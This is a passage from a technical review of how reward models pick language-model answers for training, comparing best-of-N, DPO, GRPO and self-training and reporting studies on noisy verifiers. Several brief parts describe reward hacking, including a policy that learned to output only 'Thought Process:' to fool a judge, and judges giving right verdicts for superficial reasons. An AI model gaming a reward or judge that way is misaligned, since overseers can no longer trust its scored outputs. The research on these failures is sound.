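The improvement in selection is also narrow. The same object check supplied the caption labels and measured the result, so the experiment shows that the captions mention fewer absent objects, not that they are better in general. On questions about images, the new head only matched an earlier one. Mentions of absent objects still fell by 4.1 points on caption prompts that the researchers had left out of training, so the head had not simply memorised its training prompts.

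Training a reward model on the policy's answers helps only if the labels capture differences that matter when choosing among those answers. Another reward head was trained to prefer human captions to the policy's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing would give 50%, and its picks mentioned objects that weren't in the image more often than random picks did. Li and colleagues concluded that it had learned to distinguish human writing from model writing, which is useless when the same model wrote every candidate.

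They also trained the policy on pairs of its own captions, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when an edited-caption head chose the pairs, to 41.4% when the automatic checks chose them, and to 41.2% when the pairs were random. Training on the edited-caption head's pairs also made the captions 7% shorter, which leaves fewer chances to mention an absent object. So a better selector had no clear advantage as a source of training pairs in this small experiment.

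### When benchmark leaders are poor teachers

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Above a modest threshold, a higher RewardBench 2 score made little difference to the result. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised the policy's average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

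Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different line of models than the policy. They did much worse, often failing to improve the policy at all. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Best-of-16 results remained in line with the benchmark scores, so the problem was specific to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

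An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models of the time, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training with them.

### Why the spread of scores matters for gradients

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation based on how reinforcement learning uses scores. For one question, a policy-gradient method changes the policy's weights in the direction

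E[(r(y) − V) ∇ log π(y)],

where r(y) is the score of answer y, V is the average score of the policy's answers, π(y) is the probability of y under the policy, and E is the average over the policy's answers. An answer that scores above V becomes more probable, and one that scores below V becomes less probable. If all the likely answers score close to V, the update is close to zero.

Suppose half of a policy's answers to 17 × 24 are correct. Reward model A gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49. Reward model B is meant to give correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, but it gives the opposite score 20% of the time for each kind. A's ranking is perfect, so best-of-N with A returns a correct answer whenever the N samples include one. With B, at most 80% of the selected answers are correct, however large N is. But a correct answer scores only 0.01 above the mean under A, compared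 with 0.3 on average under B, so the first updates from B push the policy towards correct answers about 30 times as hard.

Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model whose scores vary widely overall can still have low variance for a given policy if it scores that policy's usual answers almost equally. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

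To test this, they added a sixth reward model to the five in the table. It ranked answers exactly as the gold reward did, but its reward variance was only 0.111, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the training questions had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

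The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful. They depend partly on the sixth model, which the researchers made to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The researchers also note that other sets of reward models can give different results. Among the five ordinary models, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together, so we can't tell from them which matters more. Accuracy also becomes more important later in training, when the gold reward can plateau or fall because of reward hacking.

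High variance isn't sufficient either. Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models. The least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the gold reward. The best reward model differed between policies.

The selection step in best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so none of this applies to it. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as multiplying A's scores by 50 or by 0.001, leaves every pick unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. A developer can therefore ignore reward variance when choosing a reward model to pick fine-tuning data, but not when choosing one to supply raw scores for reinforcement learning.

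### Errors that help one use and hurt another

A larger experiment confirms that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts training results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies (1 to 3 billion parameters), each against 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in gold reward was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

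One reason is that ordinary accuracy counts every ranking error equally. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but scores the bad answer below the policy's average, training still makes the bad answer less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when all the worse answers score below that average. It usually predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

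Some reward errors can speed up training. In a simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy initially wrote the mediocre answer more often than the best one. Training on the true values first made the policy concentrate on the mediocre answer, and progress stalled there. When the mediocre answer was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved directly towards the best one.

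The same error would damage best-of-N selection. If the N candidates include the mediocre answer, worth 0.8, but not the best one, the mediocre answer is the correct choice. A reward model that scores it −1 can't distinguish it from the bad answers, so a bad answer may end up in the training set.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasoning, so we can check whether a correct verdict was reached for good reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took comparisons for which human experts had explained their preferences and used GPT-5 to break each explanation into separate reasons. They then had 19 language models act as judges, choosing the better answer and listing five reasons. Another model matched the two lists, counting each reason at most once. The paper's measure, rationale consistency, is the average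 share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts, o3 and o3-mini all preferred the second answer. The experts' four reasons included that the first answer exceeded the limit and never named the product. o3 gave three of the four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised the second answer for its emoji and for a heading describing the advertisements as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length.

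The two models chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often overall, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", although the test provides no evidence that the models intend to deceive. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. A low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, because the judge may have valid reasons that the experts left out, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that determined its verdict.

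A reward model that prefers the better answer for superficial reasons can still be a poor selector. For example, a heading that promises short advertisements may identify the better of two answers from different authors, but it doesn't help if every candidate from the policy has the same heading. A policy that trains on the chosen answers can also learn to write the heading without keeping the advertisements short.

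Rationale consistency fell when training rewarded only correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the human ones. This raised consistency from 25% to 37% and improved accuracy on two benchmarks by 3 and 7 percentage points compared with rewarding verdicts alone. When they used the resulting reward model to train a policy, the policy's creative writing results improved by 7%. The method needs human explanations, which a developer may not have in subjects where labels are already scarce.

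### Good selection despite poor judgement of steps

Best-of-N accuracy is a more direct test than a benchmark, but it can also miss weaknesses. Gan and colleagues compared their full process reward model, trained on final-answer correctness and human step labels, with a version trained only on final-answer correctness.

| Test | Full version | Final-answer labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N accuracy | 74.4% | 74.2% |
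| Finding the first wrong step (ProcessBench) | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| Policy accuracy after reinforcement learning | 65.4% | 61.6% |

The two versions are nearly identical when measured by best-of-N alone. The test counted a pick as correct if its final answer was right, and the researchers ranked candidates by the score of the last step, so a model could do well by judging the final answer and ignoring the reasoning before it.

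Reinforcement learning showed the difference because the step scores guided the policy only when all its sampled answers to a question were wrong. In the same study, a standard process reward model trained on human step labels raised best-of-N accuracy from 64.4% to 69.1%. But a policy trained with that reward model's step scores reached only 59.0%, compared with 59.2% before training and 63.0% after training with an answer checker alone.

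A best-of-N test that checks only final answers is therefore not enough for a developer who fine-tunes on whole solutions, flawed reasoning included.

### What to measure before using a reward model

The most informative test is to run the intended selection on questions with known answers. The developer samples M candidates per question from the current policy, with M at least as large as the intended N, and scores them all. A single pool then gives the accuracy for every N up to M. If the candidates are in order of score, with no ties, the one in position r wins a random draw of N with probability

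C(M − r, N − 1) / C(M, N).

The expected accuracy on that question is the sum of these probabilities over the correct candidates. With M = 64 and N = 16, the top candidate wins 25% of the draws and the second wins 19%.

Best-of-N accuracy means little without pass@1 and coverage, which are the accuracies a random selector and a perfect selector would achieve. Ding and colleagues had several process reward models choose among eight answers to mathematics questions. Four of them, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had average accuracies between 68.7% and 70.1%. The policy's single most likely answers were right 66.7% of the time and coverage was 75.7%, so the 1.4-point difference between the lowest and highest of the four was the difference between achieving 22% and 38% of the possible gain.

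Evaluations should also report results separately by difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. One reward model picks correctly on 99% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones, while another picks correctly on 84% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. Both average 57%, but the second supplies twice as many correct solutions to the hard questions, which the policy most needs to learn. The test should be repeated as the policy improves, because the Math-Shepherd reward model lost its advantage over choosing the most common answer once its policy had trained against it.

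Where no answer key exists, experts can estimate selection accuracy by checking only the candidate the reward model picks for each question. With 200 questions, the standard error is at most about 3.5 percentage points. If the experts also check one random candidate per question, they can estimate pass@1 and see whether the reward model selects better than chance. If they read the whole solution, they can also count the right answers that rest on bad reasoning.

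## How is a model trained on the answers a reward model picks?

A developer can train the policy to imitate the highest-scoring candidate, to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, to match the distribution of best-of-N choices, or to earn high scores through reinforcement learning. These procedures use different parts of the reward model's output, so the same scoring error can affect the policy differently in each. In the multiplication example, the reward model gives a wrong answer the highest score. The four candidates for 17 × 24 give 398, 408, 408 and 418, with scores of 1.9, 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3, and only 408 is correct.

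### Imitating the top-scoring answer

The simplest procedure is to sample several answers to each question, score them with the reward model, and fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring one. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the kept examples, where π is the policy, x is the question and y is the kept answer. This loss doesn't include the score, so an answer that won by 0.01 counts as much as one that won by 3.

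*RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is an early version of this loop. It hypothesizes that relying on the rank of the scores makes the method more robust to noise in them. Ranking does not help, however, when an answer comes first because the reward model overrated it.

ReST (reinforced self-training), from the same year, adds the policy's samples to a dataset in one stage and trains the policy on that dataset in another, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). Meta also fine-tuned Llama 2 on top-scoring samples. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta updated the reward model alongside the policy by collecting new human judgements of the latest policy's answers.

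*Helios* (2025), a report on a language model for the energy sector, still uses a reward model this way. It trains the reward model on pairs of better and worse answers, ranks each question's candidates by score and fine-tunes for five epochs on the top k, which it calls the "gold standard". In the multiplication example, k = 2 would keep 398 and one of the 408s, and the policy would train on both with equal weight. By contrast, the four-candidate pipeline in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* collected about a million examples, each of which had to pass a check against known answers.

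Some pipelines use a threshold instead of a ranking. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that keeps any answer scoring at least τ. With unlimited data, one round of fine-tuning would restrict the policy to its accepted answers, and a second round would change nothing. With finite data, the error term in the paper's guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of accepted examples. A better policy gets more answers accepted, so its next round has more data. If acceptance rises from 20% to 60% of 10,000 questions, the training set grows from 2,000 to 6,000 examples. Growth stops when nearly every question has an accepted answer, which helps explain why the gains level off.

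For reasoning tasks, the analysis assumes that a score of 1 means the answer is correct. If a reward model supplies the score, a rising acceptance rate shows only that more answers pass its threshold.

### Preferring the best answer to the worst

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses a candidate that the reward model scored badly.

1. Sample N candidates for each question and score them.
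2. Label the highest-scoring one y_w and the lowest-scoring one y_l, and discard the rest.
3. Freeze a copy of the policy as the reference, π_ref.
4. Train the policy to minimise L = −log σ(h), where

h = β [ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ].

5. Optionally, go back to step 1 with the new policy, which also becomes the new reference.

The margin h measures how far the policy has shifted towards y_w and away from y_l since training began. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The slope of the loss is −βσ(−h) with respect to log π(y_w) and +βσ(−h) with respect to log π(y_l), so each training step pushes log π(y_w) up and log π(y_l) down equally strongly.

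In the example, the pair is 398 over 418, so both answers are wrong and the correct ones are not used. Suppose the policy had not generated 418. The lowest-scoring candidate would then be a correct answer, 408, and the pair would be 398 over 408. At the start, h is 0 and σ(0) is 0.5, so the training step raises log π for 398 and lowers it for 408, each with weight β/2. Fine-tuning on the top answer would also have trained the model toward 398, but it would not have directly pushed down 408.

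A misranked pair gets the most weight in training when the policy has already moved towards the correct answer. If earlier examples had shifted the policy towards 408, giving h = −2, the factor σ(−h) would be 0.88. The factor falls to 0.12 once the policy has learned the wrong preference and h reaches +2.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more general rule for one training step. An answer becomes more probable if it wins a larger share of its pairs than the current policy implies, and less probable if it wins a smaller share. If the same 408 solution appeared in four pairs and won three, its 75% win rate would exceed the initial 50%, so it would become more probable despite the one misranked pair. But best-versus-worst selection makes only one pair per question, and a long solution rarely appears word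 for word twice, so a misranked solution usually has no other pairs to offset the mistake.

The theorem treats answers as independent, but the model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one answer can also change the probability of similar ones. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the preferred answer and another with a similar meaning became more probable, while the rejected answer became less probable. With many pairs, the preferred answers often became less probable too, an effect called likelihood displacement. The loss allows this even when a pair is ranked correctly, because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log probabilities. With β = 0.1, suppose log π falls by 1 for the preferred answer and by 11 for the rejected one. Then h = 1 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, although the preferred answer is only 37% as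 likely as before.

However good the reward model is, in some pairs the rejected answer will be correct or the preferred answer will be wrong. If 90% of candidates are correct and N is 8, all eight are correct 43% of the time, and the rejected answer is then correct. If only 10% are correct, all eight are wrong 43% of the time, and the preferred answer is then wrong. A developer with an answer key could drop these questions, but the ranking alone does not identify them.

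### Imitating the whole best-of-N distribution

Training on one top answer per question gives the policy a single sample from the best-of-N distribution. One can also calculate that distribution and train the policy towards it directly.

Assume that no two different answers get the same score. For an answer y, let F be the probability that the policy writes something that scores lower. Any of the N draws can be y, and the other N − 1 must then all score lower, as in the KL calculation for best-of-N, so the target probability is

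N × F^(N − 1) × π(y).

This is accurate when y is unlikely to appear twice among the candidates. The exact value is (F + π(y))^N − F^N.

With N = 16, an answer that outscores 99% of the others becomes 13.8 times as likely as before, and a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the top 17% of answers (F > 0.83) become more likely.

The best-of-N target is also the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. Kim and colleagues restate the standard result that the policy which maximises expected reward r minus β times the KL divergence from π is proportional to π(y) e^(r/β). Setting r = log F and β = 1/(N − 1) gives F^(N − 1) π(y), which is the best-of-N target apart from a constant. A developer can therefore train towards the target by reinforcement learning with this reward and KL weight.

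1. Sample a large set of answers to each question from the original policy and score them.
2. Sample an answer from the policy in training, score it, and estimate F as the share of the original answers that scored lower.
3. Update the policy to increase the average of (N − 1) log F minus the KL divergence from the original policy.
4. Go back to step 2.

Variational best-of-N uses this objective, and a related method, BOND, trains towards the same target with a different measure of distance. Both need only each answer's rank among the policy's answers but, unlike fine-tuning on the winner, they also use the losing candidates' ranks. We can illustrate this roughly by estimating F for each multiplication candidate from the other three. With N = 4, the values of F³ are in the ratio 27 : 8 : 1 : 0, so the scoring error still puts 75% of the target's weight on 398, but the two correct solutions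 share the other 25%.

The formula also implies that selection compounds quickly over repeated rounds. If an answer from the original policy has probability F of scoring below some level, that probability becomes F^N after one round of perfect imitation and F^(N²) after a second round with the same reward model. Three rounds with N = 16 would therefore match a single selection from 4,096 candidates. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, accuracy peaked near N = 16 and was lower than a random pick's by N = 4,096. Real fine-tuning imitates the selected answers less exactly, so selection compounds more slowly.

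### Rewarding every candidate

Reinforcement learning can use the score of every candidate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for reasoning models, compares each candidate's score with those of the other candidates for the same question.

1. Sample a group of candidates for each question.
2. Give each candidate a reward r_i.
3. Calculate its advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, over the group.
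4. Raise the probability of the tokens in candidates with positive advantages and lower it for those with negative ones, within a limit on the size of each step and with a penalty on KL divergence.
5. Sample new candidates from the updated policy and repeat.

The reward can be the reward model's score. Alternatively, the developer can take the final answer of the top-scoring candidate as a pseudo-label and give each candidate a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. This resembles labelling by majority vote, except that the reward model chooses the label.

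| Candidate | Score | Advantage from the scores | Advantage from the picked label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 (wrong) | 1.9 | 1.28 | 1.73 |
| 408 (correct) | 1.2 | 0.41 | −0.58 |
| 408 (correct) | 0.7 | −0.22 | −0.58 |
| 418 (wrong) | −0.3 | −1.47 | −0.58 |

Both versions favour 398, but the scores also favour one of the correct solutions and penalise 418 most, while the picked label penalises both correct solutions as much as 418. If the top candidate had answered 408, the label would have favoured both correct solutions, even if one had a low score. Using the label therefore makes training depend on one choice per question and ignores the quality of the working.

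Dividing by the standard deviation largely removes the problem of scores that are correctly ordered but too close together, because scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. But if all the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the division makes that noise as large as a real difference in quality.

### A complete loop: Qwen2.5-Math

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, with up to 72 billion parameters, combine several of these procedures. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a loop in which the reward model helps choose the policy's training data and a later policy helps build a new reward model.

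1. The best current model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. If the problem has a known answer, the developers keep the top k solutions by reward score among those that reach it.
3. If the problem is synthetic and has no definitive answer, a vote weighted by the reward model selects the most plausible solutions, and the developers keep the top k of these by score.
4. They fine-tune the policy on the kept solutions.
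5. They sample six solutions per problem from newer versions of the policy, label each by checking its final answer, and train a new reward model on the results.
6. The new reward model guides the next round of selection.

Step 1 uses about 580,000 English and 500,000 Chinese problems, and the final set of written solutions contains 2.5 million examples. The reward model for the previous generation, Qwen2-Math, was trained on 206,000 English problems. The Qwen2.5-Math reward model was trained on 618,000 English and Chinese problems, with solutions from Qwen2.5-Math itself.

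The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, with two new layers that output a score. If k of the six solutions to a problem are correct, training compares each correct one with each wrong one and averages the pairwise logistic loss over the k(6 − k) pairs. The developers drop problems where all six are correct or all six are wrong, since these give no pairs. They also add solutions from other model sizes and intermediate versions to balance the data.

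The labels for the new reward model come from checking answers, not from the old reward model's choices. A wrong pick in step 3 can therefore enter the policy's training data without becoming a label for the next reward model. It can still influence that reward model indirectly, because the reward model starts from a policy trained on the pick.

After fine-tuning, the developers apply GRPO to 66,000 problems on which two to five of eight sampled solutions were correct. Each of the 32 candidates per problem gets the reward

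r = σ(0.5 r_m) + (r_v − 1),

where r_m is the reward model's score and r_v is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. A correct answer always earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. The reward model can rank answers within each group but cannot lift a wrong answer above a correct one. With this formula, the advantage of 398 in the multiplication example changes from 1.28 to −0.74, while the correct solutions get 1.04 and 0.93.

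The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9% on seven English-language tests, compared with 58.5% for its predecessor. Yang and colleagues also enlarged the pre-training data from 700 billion to over a trillion tokens and started from newer base models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the loop. They relied on the reward model most for synthetic problems, which had no answer key, and even there they also used a vote to select answers.

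### Training the reward model on its own choices

A developer without an answer key cannot rebuild the reward model this way, but can use the current one to label new comparisons and then train a new reward model on them. West-of-N, a method by Pace and colleagues, does this with the same pairs of best- and worst-scored answers that developers use for DPO.

1. Train a base model on human comparisons.
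2. Have the policy write N answers to each unlabelled question.
3. Use the base model to find the best and the worst, and record the best as preferred.
4. Optionally, discard pairs with low confidence or with answers the policy would rarely write.
5. Train a new reward model on equal amounts of human and West-of-N comparisons.

The main test used summaries of Reddit posts, with an 11-billion-parameter policy and reward model and N = 64. The researchers measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons. They also used each reward model to select the best of 64 summaries, then had a separate preference model compare the selected summary with an unselected one.

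| Comparisons added to the human data | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples, labelled by the base model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best of N over a random sample | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best of N over worst of N | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling two ordinary samples slightly reduced accuracy and changed the win rate by far less than the standard error, which is about one percentage point for 1,000 test questions. Pairing the best sample with the worst improved both accuracy and the win rate.

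The likely reason is that two random answers are often close in quality, so their labels are noisy. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The base model would then correctly rank a random pair 75% of the time, but the best and worst of 64 answers more than 99% of the time, because their scores are far apart. Pace and colleagues checked the labels with GPT-4 and found that label accuracy did rise with N.

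They also prove that if the base model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows without limit. The proof assumes that in some pair of answers, one is certain to be preferred. It also requires the error to be small for every pair, a much stronger condition than a low average error. They acknowledge that a large N could lead to reward hacking of the base model, but they saw no sign of it up to N = 64.

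Part of the gain may come from transferring the base model's existing skill into a more convenient form, with the added benefit of training on the policy's own answers. The base model chose the pairs by comparing two answers directly, and was already 72.5% accurate. The new reward model, which scores one answer at a time, reached the same accuracy. The gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate, and the experiments covered summaries and conversation, not reasoning.

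Other methods keep ordinary pairs but discard uncertain labels. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama3-8B on a sixteenth of a labelled dataset, then had it label the rest. They kept the labels to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.8, retrained the model, and repeated this for three rounds. Accuracy on the first RewardBench rose from 68.8% to 84.2%, close to the 86.2% from using all the human labels. But on difficult chat comparisons, accuracy peaked at 64.0% in the second round and then fell to 59.2%. When the researchers used a smaller reward model to label DPO pairs, self-training the reward model raised the resulting policy's score on the conversation test MT-Bench from 1.76 to 2.29.

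Later rounds of training can add little or reduce accuracy. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, started with 15% of the human labels and improved accuracy by 7.88 percentage points on average. The first round contributed most. The second, which used similarly clear-cut examples, helped least and reduced accuracy for one model, so they changed the selection rule for the third round to include pairs of answers closer in quality.

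*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) extends self-training to a generative reward model. A separate model learns to write a justification for a given label from 40,500 comparisons that humans have explained. It then writes justifications for a million existing labels and for three batches of labels predicted by the reward model. For each batch, the researchers start with 750,000 comparisons and keep the 500,000 labels predicted with the most confidence. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 gave worse results.

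The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative model and 76.0% for a scalar model trained on the same million labels. Self-training without the written justifications reached 80.4%, so most of the improvement depended on them. The two baselines also did not learn from the human explanations, so unlabelled data cannot account for the whole difference. The justifying model writes an argument for whatever label it receives, so if a wrong label passes the confidence filter, the reward model learns both the label and an argument for it.

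All of these methods favour comparisons that are easy for the current model. At large N, best-of-N selection often depends on close comparisons between high-scoring candidates, which confidence filters tend to remove. Pace and colleagues suggest that these borderline pairs may still be useful if people label them.

### What each procedure uses and discards

| Procedure | What is trained | What is discarded | How a wrong pick enters |
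|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the top answer | Policy | The other candidates and all score gaps | As an example to imitate |
| DPO on best and worst | Policy | The middle candidates and the size of the gap | As the preferred answer, sometimes with a correct answer as the rejected one |
| Best-of-N distillation | Policy | Score gaps, but not ranks | As extra probability that depends on its rank |
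| Reinforcement learning on scores | Policy | With GRPO, the overall scale of the scores | As a positive advantage for an overrated answer |
| Reinforcement learning on a picked label | Policy | The scores and the quality of the working | As a reward for every matching answer and a penalty for every correct one |
| Self-training on confident comparisons | Reward model | Most close calls | As a label for the next reward model, which then selects the policy's data |

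## What do wrongly picked answers do to the model trained on them?

Training on a wrongly picked answer makes the policy more likely to write it again. If the reward model's mistakes are random, the policy usually learns more slowly. If the reward model wrongly favours something the policy can learn to produce, such as a phrase or a layout, accuracy can stall or collapse. Most experiments on this use online reinforcement learning, where a verifier scores new answers throughout training, so their results apply only partly to fine-tuning on answers picked beforehand.

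### How many accepted answers are correct

A scoring error does its first damage by becoming a false label. If a verifier accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and the policy is right with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are correct is the same as a threshold verifier's accuracy ceiling:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table uses t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 for every question.

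| Policy's pass@1 (p) | Correct and accepted, per 1,000 candidates | Wrong and accepted, per 1,000 | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 640 | 40 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 40 | 190 | 17% |

Although the verifier has the same error rates in every row, hard questions get the worst labels.

Sampling more candidates brings more of these questions into the training set. With 16 candidates, the verifier accepts at least one answer on over 98% of questions where p = 0.05. If the developer keeps one accepted answer per question, a hard question with a 17% chance of a correct label counts as much in training as an easy one with a 94% chance.

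Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct, p/(1 − p), by t/f, which is 4 here. To make 90% of the accepted answers correct at p = 0.05, t/f would have to be 171. With t = 0.8, the verifier would have to accept fewer than one in 200 wrong answers. Best-of-N selection has no threshold, but at large N it multiplies the odds by the slope of the ROC curve at its origin instead of by t/f.

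Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Mining or Synthesis?*, using mathematics data collected for DPO. They grouped questions by how many attempts the policy needed before the verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the policy needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language-model judges found at most about half as many errors, so a developer who audited the data with such a judge would have underestimated the error rate.

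Their model of the process predicts this rise. It assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. If one answer in N passes, the wrong share of accepted answers is (N − 1)f / (1 − f). With f = 0.05, that is 5% at N = 2, 37% at N = 8 and 79% at N = 16.

Rao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs selected at different values of N. Going from N = 2 to N = 16 raised the number of usable pairs from 5,246 to 16,241 but lowered the average score on five mathematics tests from 21.7 to 20.7. The extra pairs wasted computation, though both runs still beat the untrained model's 17.9. False labels may not be the only reason for the lower score. Rao and colleagues show that even a correct answer is hard to learn when it is found only once in N attempts, because making it likely requires a KL divergence that grows with log N.

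### When a noisy reward still points the right way

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected answers, so the difference between t and f matters as well as their ratio. A correct answer earns an average reward of t and a wrong one earns f. The gap between them is Youden's index,

J = t − f = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this gap does under GRPO. In their simplest case, each answer to a question is either right or wrong, and training changes p at the rate

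η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is positive, p rises towards 1. When J is negative, the policy learns to be wrong and p falls towards 0. At J = 0, there is no systematic change.

The result assumes that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on its wording or the kind of mistake. It also assumes that each update is small, that there is no KL penalty, and that the policy sometimes answers correctly, since GRPO cannot reinforce an answer the policy never samples. The analysis averages over the randomness in which answers the policy samples.

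To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the test suites. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
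| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The theory also predicts that noise with a positive J affects the speed of learning but not the final accuracy, hence the paper's title. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind.

A KL penalty changes the prediction because it pulls the policy back towards its starting point. p then settles where this pull balances the reward, and a smaller J means a lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi suggest this helps explain why random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training.

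### Why false positives cost more at the same J

In the two rows with J = 0.3, the verifier that made only false positives did worse by 1.4 points. The σ in the formula may explain why. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of answers that earn a reward. At p = 0.13, the verifier that makes only false negatives rewards about 4% of answers, so σ is 0.19. The one that makes only false positives rewards about 74%, mostly wrong answers, so σ is 0.44. Because GRPO divides by σ, the model learns more than twice as fast with the verifier that makes only false negatives.

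By the same formula, the two verifiers are equal at p = 0.5, and above that the false positives do less harm. The theory therefore supports the claim that false positives do more harm, but only when the policy usually gets the question wrong, as it does for most of the problems in this experiment.

The difference is much larger for training on accepted answers, and it has the same direction at every p. With no false positives, all the accepted answers are correct, although there are few of them. With a 70% false-positive rate and no false negatives, only 18% of the accepted answers are correct at p = 0.13. J is the same in both cases, so a developer who plans to fine-tune on accepted answers also needs to know t/f.

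### Random errors and errors the policy can learn

A reward model's errors usually depend on the answer, although the theory assumes they occur at random. Different judges also make some of the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

In a synthesis of 58 studies published in October 2026, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer or question. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

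Some policies can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Tolerance varies between models, however, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Exploitable errors can do much more harm, even if they are rare at first. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a language-model judge that tended to accept answers with a standard opening phrase. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Measuring the judge's false-positive rate before training would have revealed little of this weakness, because the policy had not yet begun writing such answers.

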